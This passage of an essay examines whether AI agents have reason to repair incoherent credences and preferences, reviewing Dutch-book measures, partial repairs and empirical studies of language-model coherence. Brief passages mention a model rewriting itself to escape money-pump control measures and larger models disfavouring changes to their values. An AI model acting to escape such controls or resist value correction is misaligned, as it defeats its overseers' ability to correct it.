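But many of them did not accept the story as Kelly would tell it. In the first survey, 109 of the 189 participants disagreed with at least one of its assumptions, as did 174 of the 301 in the second. The most common disagreement, raised by 69 people in the first survey and 106 in the second, more than a third each time, was that the character would prefer a true belief about the matter to a false one. Müller and Díaz left these people out of the main analysis, which makes the average ratings a fairer test of Kelly's case but also removes the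 participants who thought it unrealistic.

The researchers then looked at which explanations correlated with the judgement that the character ought to believe. In the first survey, that judgement had almost no correlation with the idea that ignoring the information could lead to bad decisions later (0.05), and only a weak one with the idea that it could lead to other false beliefs (0.13). Neither correlation was statistically significant. Avoiding these two consequences is the practical reason to repair credences that might affect a choice. When the researchers considered all the explanations together, only the idea that the character should prefer to believe in line with the information predicted the judgement in both surveys. In the second survey, the explanations together accounted for only 16% of the variation in people's answers.

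Müller and Díaz take this as support for instrumentalists who appeal to the aims a person ought to have. But someone who thinks that following the evidence is simply a duty could also agree that the character should prefer to do it. The researchers reply that participants agreed less with the statement that it is just a fact that she ought to. That statement did have the lower average in the first survey, 4.39 against 4.99, but it had the higher one in the second, 4.82 against 4.70. So we can't tell from the surveys whether people accept a basic norm of following the evidence. Participants also judged what someone else should believe, and the surveys didn't measure whether they would take any trouble to correct useless beliefs of their own.

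### Caring about accuracy for its own sake

The people who said that Nancy would rather be right about Delaware may have had a simple motive in mind. Someone can want true beliefs without wanting to do anything with them. For an agent with this wish, having an accurate credence is itself an outcome, so it has an outcome-based motive to correct credences that never affect any other outcome. We can add the value it places on the improvement in accuracy to the formula:

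value of repair = P₁G₁ + P₂G₂ + … + value of the added accuracy − c

The repair can then be worth making even when every P is zero.

Wanting accuracy also helps the agent choose which coherent credences to adopt, whereas the agent with circular preferences had a motive to change but no way to decide what to become. Measured by the sum of squared distances from the truth, credences of 0.55 in p and 0.45 in not-p are more accurate than 0.6 and 0.5 whether p is true or false. The agent can therefore recognize the change as an improvement without relying on its incoherent credences. The same is true of any coherent pair in which the credence in p is between about 0.548 and 0.552, but of hardly any others. An agent that only wanted to obey the norm could instead choose 0.01 and 0.99, which would be far less accurate if p were true.

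But coherence is a poor way to get accuracy. Moving from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the inaccuracy by 0.005. Finding out whether Russell was left-handed would reduce it by 0.41 if he was and 0.61 if he wasn't. Unless looking it up takes about 80 times as much effort as adjusting the credences, a curious system gains more accuracy for its effort by looking it up. Its credences will then be nearly 1 and 0, which are also coherent. So curiosity should lead a system to gather evidence first and to adjust its credences for coherence mainly when no evidence is available.

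People's curiosity is also selective. Worsnip doubts that many of us want the truth about everything, because that would give us reason to count the unicycles in Mexico City. A system that is curious about physics may not care about Russell. It may even want to avoid an accurate belief, as Kelly does when he tries not to find out how a film ends before he sees it.

An agent that doesn't care about accuracy for its own sake may still behave as if it did. Suppose it expects to be offered a ticket that pays 1 if p is true, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it buys whenever the price is below its credence in p, its average loss compared with knowing the truth is half the squared distance between its credence and the truth. So an agent with no idea which bets it will face has a practical reason to reduce that distance, just as an agent that values accuracy for its own sake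 does. To tell the two apart, we would need a credence that the agent is sure it will never use.

A different test can separate wanting accuracy from accepting coherence as a norm. Suppose an urn contains nine red balls and one black one, which supports a credence of 0.9 that the next ball will be red and 0.1 that it won't. A system instead has credences of 0.6 and 0.3. It will never bet on the draw, and it can change only one of the two numbers. If it raises the 0.3 to 0.4, its credences will be coherent, but each will be off by 0.3. If it raises the 0.6 to 0.9, that credence will be exactly right and the other only 0.2 too high, but they will add up to 1.2. A system that aims for accuracy will make the second change, and one that aims only for coherence will make the first.

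## Whether a partial repair leaves the agent better off

A system that tries to make its credences coherent will be only partly repaired for most of the time it runs, because it has far more combinations to check than it has computing time for. In mathematics it can never finish, since no program can give credence 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, as the Alignment Forum essay *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* points out. So the advantages of full coherence can't motivate an outcome-driven agent to start. It has to expect a gain from the next step, and some steps bring no gain.

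### Measuring incoherence by the guaranteed loss

An exploiter can make a guaranteed loss as large as they like by selling bigger tickets, so to compare degrees of incoherence we have to hold the stakes fixed. One way is to allow one bet on each proposition, with a ticket that returns at most 1. The agent with credence 0.6 in p and 0.5 in not-p can then lose 0.1 for certain. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, use this limit, which has a convenient property. The largest guaranteed loss equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent:

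incoherence = the smallest value of |c₁ − k₁| + |c₂ − k₂| + …

Here the c's are the agent's credences and the k's are any coherent credences in the same propositions. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 can become coherent by lowering either one by 0.1 or both by 0.05, and the total change is 0.1 in each case.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) limit the sum of all the stakes instead. In one of their examples, a language model gives probability 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock's price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. An exploiter can buy tickets on the fall and the rise for a total of 0.7833 and sell a ticket on one or the other for 0.8167, making a profit of about 0.033 on three tickets, or 0.011 per unit staked. De Bona and Staffel prefer to limit each bet separately, because with a limit on the sum, only the agent's worst mistake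 affects its score. An agent that gives credence 0 to a logical truth gets the same score however sensible or foolish its other credences are.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives a third measure, which treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.1, and credences of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1. But the first pair scores 0.01 on this measure and the second about 0.06.

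All three measures assume that the agent prices each ticket using only its credence in that ticket's proposition, which Hedden's agents don't do. For an agent that does, the most useful measure is the one that assumes the same limits its likely exploiters face.

### Staffel's result

In *Unsettled Thoughts*, the philosopher Julia Staffel asks why anyone who will never be fully coherent should try to be less incoherent. Her answer, as Konek describes it in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, is that from any incoherent credences, there is some way of moving towards coherence that both reduces the guaranteed loss and is certain to make the credences more accurate.

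If the agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 moves straight towards 0.55 and 0.45 but stops halfway, at 0.575 and 0.475, its guaranteed loss falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Its inaccuracy, again measured by squared distance, falls by 0.00375 whether p is true or false, three quarters of the reduction from a full repair.

Whether a repair improves accuracy also depends on its direction. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) says only that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. Suppose the agent leaves its credence in p at 0.6 and lowers its credence in not-p from 0.5 to 0.4. It is now fully coherent and no longer vulnerable to a Dutch book. But if p is false, its inaccuracy has risen from 0.61 to 0.72. This complete repair could therefore leave the agent less accurate than before, which the half-finished repair could not do.

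An agent that wants to move to the nearest coherent credences must choose how to measure distance. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) calls this kind of repair minimal mutilation and notes that measuring the distance in the opposite direction can give a different answer. For example, if an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.5 in its negation, minimizing squared distance gives 0.55 and 0.45, while scaling both down in proportion gives a slightly different result, about 0.545 and 0.455.

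### Konek's correction

An agent can easily reduce its guaranteed loss without doing itself any good. Moving all its credences a tenth of the way towards any coherent set removes at least a tenth of the loss, and some coherent sets are absurd. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. An agent that moved towards those credences would lose less to exploiters but make terrible investments.

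Jason Konek objects to Staffel along these lines. Credences are useful because they guide action. An agent's resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well its credences guide its actions, because conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters may both be perfectly coherent.

His main example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. Joshua has credence 0.2 in heads, as he should, but also 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them would end his exposure to Dutch books and reduce his inaccuracy from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin landed.

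Now suppose Joshua has to choose between two options:

| | Heads | Tails | Average, given the coin's real chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If he decides by his credence in heads, the only one of his credences that was right, he correctly chooses G. But the repair raises that credence toward 0.5, and once it passes 1/3, he switches to F and does worse by 0.8 on average.

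Joshua would do better to leave his credence in heads alone and raise the other towards 0.8. If he goes halfway, to 0.2 and 0.5, his guaranteed loss falls by as much as it would if he moved halfway towards 0.5 and 0.5, but his expected inaccuracy is 0.41 instead of 0.545. He does give up the guarantee of becoming more accurate, because if the coin lands heads his inaccuracy will be 0.89, which is worse than where he started. An agent that does what it expects to work best will accept that risk. Staffel's advice to move towards the nearest coherent credences was a default for people who have no idea which of their credences is at fault.

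Konek keeps Staffel's strategy but replaces the measure of practical value. His measure is how far choices based on a credence fall short of the best available, averaged over the two-option decisions the agent might face. He proves that some small move towards coherence is certain to improve both accuracy and this average, provided the agent's ways of measuring the two are similar enough. He admits that he offers no proper defence of this condition, and his proof covers only a proposition and its negation.

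An agent that cares only about outcomes can ignore the condition, since it doesn't value accuracy for its own sake. The averaging is a bigger problem for it. If Joshua knows that he is about to choose between F and G, and decides by his credence in tails, raising that credence makes no difference until it passes 2/3. Going from 0.2 to 0.6 takes him two thirds of the way to the right answer but gains him nothing. Small steps are worth taking when an agent doesn't know what it will have to decide, but one that does know may need a single large step, or none if the credence doesn't affect its decision.

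### Learning with incoherent credences

An agent doesn't have to finish repairing its credences before it can learn from new evidence. De Bona and Staffel point out that people update incoherent credences all the time without becoming wildly incoherent. They propose that an incoherent agent should plan its updates so that an exploiter can't guarantee it a larger loss than before.

In a version of their example, Jane and Clara have credence 0.4 that the corner shop is open and has bread, and 0.4 that it is open and has none. But they have credence 0.9 that it is open and 0.1 that it is closed. An exploiter can take 0.1 from either woman by selling her a ticket on "open" for 0.9 and buying tickets from her on the two ways of being open for 0.4 each. Jane plans to have credence 0.5 that the shop has bread if she learns that it is open, and Clara plans to have credence 0.3 if she learns the same.

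Jane's plan does not increase her guaranteed loss. Clara's plan raises hers from 0.1 to about 0.23, because an exploiter who knows her plan can trade with her both before and after she learns that the shop is open. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would, like Jane's, have left the guaranteed loss unchanged. De Bona and Staffel call this kind of planning *tolerant conditionalization*. It extends conditionalization, the standard rule for coherent agents.

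Clara's mistake can be expensive if the stakes are high. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates that an exploiter can take D/(1 + D) of a forecaster's wealth, where D is the largest gap between the probabilities the forecaster gives now and those it should expect to give after updating. A gap of 0.25 puts a fifth of the forecaster's wealth at risk.

An agent that follows a tolerant plan ends up with coherent credences once the evidence arrives, so if it expects to find out soon whether the shop is open, it has less reason to repair its credences today. De Bona and Staffel don't regard their rule as a requirement. They think an agent that discovers what caused its incoherence should correct that mistake, even if the rule would have recommended something else. Joshua is in this position, because he knows the coin.

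The benefit of a partial repair may also not last. Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* describes two agents who spread their confidence over every possible bias of a coin. A coherent agent's confidence would add up to 1. The first agent's adds up to infinity and the second's to about 3.14, so the second is closer to coherence. After one toss, both adjust their confidence in each bias according to how well it predicted the result, without rescaling the total. If the coin lands heads, the first agent's total becomes exactly 1 and the second's becomes about 1.57. If the first agent had adopted the second's credences before the toss, heads would have left it less coherent than if it had done nothing. This can't happen to agents that rescale their credences to a total of 1 whenever they update, but updating already repairs their credences, so they have little reason to spend resources on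 a repair beforehand.

### A fix that only moves the loss

Suppose p and q can't both be true, and an agent has the credences in the first column:

| | Original | Lower p | Lower not-p | Adjust all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| not-p | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| p or q | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Guaranteed loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

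The agent notices that its credences in p and not-p add up to 1.2, which exposes it to a loss of 0.2. It lowers its credence in p to 0.3, and the pair now adds up to 1.

But its credence in "p or q" no longer equals the sum of its credences in p and q. An exploiter can sell the agent a ticket on "p or q" for 0.80 and buy tickets on p and q from it for 0.30 each. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the agent loses 0.20 again. If the repair took any effort, the agent is worse off than before.

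Lowering not-p to 0.5 would have removed the whole loss. Considering only p and not-p, the two fixes look equally good. They differ only because p is also connected to q, so changing p creates an inconsistency there. With more connections, lowering p can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the agent also has credence 0.1 in r, which excludes both p and q, and 0.6 in "p or r". Lowering p then breaks two sums, and the guaranteed loss doubles to 0.4.

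The last column shows the repair that Staffel's result leads to if we measure accuracy by squared distance. This repair reduces inaccuracy by 0.024 whether p is true, q is true or neither is. It changes all four credences a little, so an agent that looks only at p and not-p would not find it.

Whether lowering p helps also depends on the stakes. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) uses a version of the theorem about guaranteed losses that sets a separate limit for each bet. If exploiters can stake up to 10 each on p and not-p but only 1 each on q and "p or q", the original credences expose the agent to a loss of 2, and lowering p reduces it to 0.2. So an agent can have good reason to fix the pair with the highest betting limits, even if the fix creates a smaller guaranteed loss elsewhere.

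Following a correct rule can make an incoherent agent worse off. Coherent agents set their credence in A, supposing B, by dividing their credence in both by their credence in B. De Bona and Staffel consider someone like Jane whose credence that the shop is closed is 0.2 instead of 0.1. Her credence is 0.9 that the shop is open and 0.4 that it is open and has bread, so under the rule her credence that it has bread, supposing it is open, should be 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Her guaranteed loss is then 0.144, compared with 0.1 if she breaks the rule and has credence 0.5. The rule carries an error into this credence because it uses her credence that the shop is open, which is one of the credences that need correcting.

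Repairs to preferences can go wrong in a similar way. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes a car buyer who chooses the cheaper of two cars unless the prices are within $1,000 of each other, in which case the safer one wins. The buyer has three cars to compare:

- Car A costs $19,000 and has 4 stars for safety.
- Car B costs $18,600 and has 2.5 stars.
- Car C costs $17,800 and has 1 star.

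The buyer prefers A to B and B to C for safety, but C to A for price. Always choosing the cheapest car would be an easy way to remove the circle, but the buyer would then choose C, the one-star car, over B to save $800. Putting a price on each star, as the academic could on each step in rank, would be a better repair but take more thought.

### Finding the step that helps

Paleka and colleagues tried local repairs on real forecasts. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a language model's forecast, generates logically related questions, and adjusts the answers until no one could profit from the differences between them. The forecasts became more consistent on the kinds of check the program used, but not on other kinds, and they didn't become more accurate. Among different forecasters, though, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. This is probably because good forecasting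 tends to produce consistency, while repairing inconsistencies does less to improve forecasts.

A system that checks its own credences can also miss most of what is wrong with them. Andrews and Sarkar note that their measure never falls as they ask about more events. When they questioned a model about one stock at a time, an exploiter could guarantee an average profit of about 0.0021 per unit staked. In a related test with two stocks, adding questions about both together raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, an increase that separate checks of each stock would have missed.

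So even when some step would help, the step a system notices may not. This weakens the outcome-based motive by an amount we can estimate. Suppose the agent with four credences expects to lose 2 if it does nothing, and making any repair loses it 1.5, whether or not the repair works. If the agent knows that it should lower its credence in not-p, it gains 0.5 by doing so. If it can't tell which credence to lower and tosses a coin, it has only an even chance of preventing the loss of 2. The repair then saves it 1 on average, which is less than the 1.5 it loses by making the repair, so it should leave its credences alone.

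A self-modifying system has an advantage over people because it can try a repair on a copy of its credences and recalculate the guaranteed loss before adopting it. For four credences this takes almost no time. But the calculation covers only the propositions the system includes. If it includes only p and not-p, lowering its credence in p will appear to eliminate the loss. Evidence can still help in that case. If the system remembers why it gave p a credence of 0.5, and the reason still looks good, it can lower its credence in not-p instead, without considering q.

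## How training makes language models more or less coherent

An agent can become coherent without repairing itself. Designers can build coherence in, training can reward it, and competition can eliminate systems that lack it. Levine (2026) sketches the argument from competition in *Math for AI Safety*: money pumps make agents with circular preferences poorer, so the agents that last may look as if they maximize some objective, even if nobody designed them to. Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, puts an objective into training directly by scoring an agent's actions with a numerical reward.

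Suppose a developer tests a hundred trading programs for a month and keeps the ten that made the most money. Few of the ten will have circular preferences about goods they traded often, but none of them looked for a flaw in itself or needed a motive or norm to remove one. The developer can predict that the next batch will also be coherent about those goods, but not that a program with circular preferences about something it never traded will remove them when it notices them. As in Omohundro's markets, selection acts only on flaws that hurt performance at the time. So if a model becomes more coherent during training, that supports a prediction of coherence but gives very little evidence about self-repair.

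Some researchers want to train models for coherence deliberately. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using the size of the best Dutch book against a model's stated probabilities as a penalty. A model that answers 0.6 for p and 0.5 for not-p would be penalized until the two numbers added up to 1. Coherent forecasts can still be absurd, so something else in the training has to keep them accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes Dutch-book losses as a training objective, and distinguishes this from rewarding a model for giving the same answer each time. A model that always answers 0.6 for p and 0.5 for not-p would earn that reward despite being incoherent.

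### Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors are exploitable

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models produce text prevents them from being coherent. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system then picks a word based on those probabilities. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and someone asks a model three questions in separate sessions. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These probabilities are coherent, but if the system always gives the most likely answer, it denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B".

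Some philosophers think a rational person may guess in this way, so Goldstein extends the argument to bets. In his example, the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are:

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model answers 30% for A and 40% for B because those are the probabilities under the first hypothesis, which is the most likely. But the second and third hypotheses both put "A or B" at 30%, and their combined probability is 0.6, so the model answers 30% for "A or B". If it trades tickets that pay $100 at these prices, it will buy one on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person who was unsure among the same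 hypotheses would average them and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", and the first two add up to the third.

Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. If it always gives the more probable answer, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, because each of these preferences has a total probability of 0.6. Majority votes can give a company board circular preferences in the same way. A model that picks its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities does even worse, because it can contradict itself when asked the same question twice.

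If Goldstein is right, a model could know that it is exploitable and still accept the bets, since knowing this doesn't change how it turns probabilities into text. He suggests that people could use money pumps to drain the resources of a dangerous AI system even if it knew what they were doing. A system that could rewrite itself might escape by changing how it chooses its outputs, but that would be a much larger change than revising a preference.

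The word "never" in Goldstein's title depends on two assumptions. One is that the model's word probabilities are consistent with what the questions mean, so that the probability of "yes" to "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of "yes" to A and "yes" to B. The other is that the model stays uncertain, for instance by giving no hypothesis about the chances more than half the probability. A model that broke either assumption in the right way could give coherent answers. Goldstein expects training to prevent this, because human writing contains many conflicting claims, and a model predicts it best by spreading its probability among them.

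### One conversation, and reasoning before answering

Goldstein concedes that his result may not apply within a single conversation, because a model's earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing. Once it has written that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, a capable model can be almost certain that the answer for "A or B" is 70%. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. Each conversation might contain a coherent agent whose opinions differ from those of the agents in other conversations.

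A conversation constrains the model's later answers, as a resolute agent's plan constrains its later choices. But it doesn't change the underlying model, so this is closer to a workaround than a repair. The old answers don't constrain those in a new conversation unless the system keeps notes and reads them.

Andrews and Sarkar provide evidence for the concession. They asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 events about a stock's return the next day. When they asked each question in a separate session, an exploiter could guarantee a small profit. When they asked all 14 in one query, the profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce.

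The argument's implications are less clear for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Goldstein considers such training irrelevant because the model still produces text from word probabilities. But he expects those probabilities to stay spread out because the model has to predict varied human writing. Reinforcement learning instead rewards good answers, and a model can score well by putting nearly all its probability on one of them. A model that reasons also continues its own text, so it can write out the three hypotheses, calculate the average, and then put nearly all its probability on 21% coming next. Andrews describes earlier tests in which models often violated axioms of rational choice, but did so much less when they used more reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while working towards an answer.

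Still, separate sessions may not reason their way to matching answers. Andrews and Sarkar put every question to GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, five times, with settings that let the answers vary, and 95% of its answers were identical all five times. Since it was nearly certain what to answer, it should have avoided the source of incoherence that Goldstein identified, but it was incoherent anyway. A model that is certain of answers that don't fit together must be breaking the other assumption, that its probabilities respect what the questions mean. Training that makes a model more decisive therefore removes the source that Goldstein identified, but can leave another in place.

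### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

The best-known evidence that language models become more coherent as they get larger comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models chose which of two outcomes they would prefer. The researchers then sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated how often the preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% in the largest. In larger models, a utility function fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices better, and the utilities of lotteries were closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes.

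Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent rather than inconsistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models chose consistently with respect to the economic content of investment portfolios, but often weighted identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions changed. This resembles the sensitivity to presentation that Ramsey complained of. A trader who decides which option comes first could exploit a model whose preferences look coherent when averaged over both orders.

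Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, object to fitting a single utility function. Analyses like Mazeika's treat a model's inconsistent choices as random noise around one ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption on seven open-weight models, which compared every pair in sets of 50 jokes, 50 American cities, 50 radioactive isotopes and 50 people whom a runaway car might hit. The researchers asked each question in four wordings and with the two options in both orders.

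If the choices came from a single noisy ranking, a model that picked X over Y 90% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time would have to pick X over Z at least 90% of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than noise could explain, in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

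The two sets of results are compatible. If the model in the example above picked X over Z 70% of the time, it would break Chawla's rule, but its majority preferences would still rank X, Y and Z without a circle. A low rate of circles therefore doesn't show that the choices come from one utility function.

A mixture of several coherent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. We would expect this from Goldstein's argument, since his circle arises when a model divides its probability among rankings. The effective number of rankings had no simple relation to model size. Between Gemma 3 12B and the newer, larger Gemma 4 31B, it fell from 1.93 to 1.00 on the car dilemmas but rose from 1.00 to 3.12 on jokes.

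Some of the mixtures reflected ignorance more than conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use two rankings of the American cities by size, one with Denver third and another with it 41st. Looking up the population would settle the matter without appealing to consistency, as the notice at the bus stop did for Marta.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 a series of choices designed to test transitivity in people. The models' choices were mostly transitive, and the only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions. These are old models, but the result suggests that later training can introduce circular preferences as well as remove them.

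Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate another person's preferences in amounts of money. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, then $20 should make up for getting the lamp instead of the chair. The models' answers departed from this pattern enough that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. The test concerns the models' judgements about someone else's preferences, not any preferences of their own.

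### Consistent answers that may not motivate

On the outcome-based view, a model's preferences matter only if they influence what it does. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But the models were still only answering questions, so this result doesn't show whether their preferences influence what they do in other tasks.

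*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and never below 88.9%. By this measure, the models' preferences were very consistent. Yet the study reports that these preferences failed to become incentives for the models' behaviour. A model like this could rank outcomes consistently without having an outcome-based motive to protect that ranking.

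Mazeika and colleagues also had models rate futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models gave lower ratings to more severe reversals. If these ratings predict behaviour, they are evidence against the idea that models would repair their own incoherence, because an agent can remove a circular preference only by giving up one of the preferences that form it. But the researchers note that the result doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

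Researchers have also built working exploits. Andrews reports that in 2025 Chadwick and colleagues constructed Dutch books and money pumps from language models' incoherent probabilities and circular preferences. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does something similar with the probabilities that language-model agents report, and sets out the bets that exploit each kind of failure. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to Linda being a feminist bank teller and 0.4 to her being a bank teller. An exploiter can sell the agent a ticket on the first claim for 0.50 and buy a ticket on the second from it for 0.40. The second ticket pays whenever the first does, so the exploiter keeps at least 0.10.

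Such exploits show that a model can lose, which is only the first step in the predicted repair. To test the remaining steps, an experimenter would have to show the model its losses, give it a way to change the attitudes that caused them, and see whether it changed them or just refused the next bet.

### Forecasts and the probability axioms

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models their 14 questions about stock returns for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit also equals the largest change to any one forecast when the whole set is made coherent in the way that keeps that change as small as possible. On average, then, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts would become coherent with changes of at most about 0.2 percentage points, while at least one of Mistral Small 3.2's would have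 to change by about 20 points.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less than coherence. Newer models were not always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than later models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for closer study because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent.

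Even this model became less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee or a phone battery at 70%, and much less coherent when they expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was 70%. Some useful material also made it considerably less coherent, including a real headline about the company and an instruction to start from past frequencies and then apply its judgement. Giving it the frequencies already worked out made it more coherent. A system whose coherence depends this much on the wording of a question could check its credences, find nothing wrong, and still be exploitable later.

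### Updating on new data

A forecaster's current probability for an event should also equal the average of the probabilities it might move to after seeing new data, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5, and new data will move it to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal chances. That is coherent, since the average is still 0.5. If the data is instead equally likely to move it to 0.7 or leave it at 0.5, the average is 0.6, which is higher than the current 0.5, so the probabilities are incoherent.

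*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* turns this into a score by dividing the square of the expected shift by the variance of the updated predictions. A coherent model scores zero. In the second case, the expected shift is 0.1 and each possible updated prediction is 0.1 from their average, so the score is 0.01/0.01 = 1.

The study tested statistical and machine-learning models on eight tabular datasets. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate on seven of them. But on all five classification tasks, TabPFN's incoherence score was at least about ten times that of a simpler method that was generally less accurate. The study did not test language models, but it cites earlier research that found the same kind of incoherence in language models learning from examples in a prompt.

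The researchers also measured action incoherence, which counts only incoherence that changes a decision. They had eight approximate models choose which data to collect next, using two rules that are equivalent for a coherent model. The rules led to different choices in 26% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. The loss from a different choice was unrelated to the incoherence score and depended mainly on the model's accuracy. An outcome-driven system in this position might therefore gain more from more accurate predictions than from more consistent ones.

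### Errors on long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else, the share of a model's error that is random. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that stays the same, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

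If a small model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.05 is variance, its error-incoherence is 0.25. A larger model with an error of 0.08, of which 0.06 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.75. The larger model is better at the task, but its mistakes are less systematic.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied. This held even when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were more systematic on easy questions but, if anything, more random on the hardest ones.

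These results bear on whether training produces systems that pursue outcomes steadily, which the prediction of self-repair assumes. They don't measure whether a model's attitudes fit together, since an agent that made the same three circular choices every time would have no variance, and one with perfectly coherent preferences could still make random slips. When Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function, the larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

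### Are the attitudes coherent, or only the answers?

None of these studies clearly separates the two. Andrews and Sarkar describe their measure as a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs. Chawla and colleagues likewise say only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

Mazeika and colleagues come closest, because they also looked inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it read the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. So the models contain information about which outcomes they will choose. But the researchers trained the probes on the same choices, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

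Goldstein makes a similar objection to other researchers' attempts to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. They have found signals that track whether a sentence is true, sometimes even when the model outputs the opposite, but he argues that a belief has to combine with desires to produce action and that these signals don't seem to do that. His example also shows how much a model's answers can differ from its internal states, since the word probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 were coherent and the answers were not. Researchers could make progress by altering the internal signal for one outcome and checking whether the model's choices about other outcomes change to fit.

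## Whether language models learn coherence as a norm from human text

Language models learn from text in which people often object to inconsistency. Voters call politicians hypocrites, reviewers notice that a paper's conclusion contradicts its data, and people admit in letters that what they want this year doesn't fit what they said last year. A model trained on this text might come to treat coherence as binding, which would give it a motive to repair even incoherences that do it no harm. But it might only have learned to write like people who care about consistency. Or, if developers rewarded it for consistent answers, it might have learned to give them only on the kinds of question they asked.

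### What each possibility predicts

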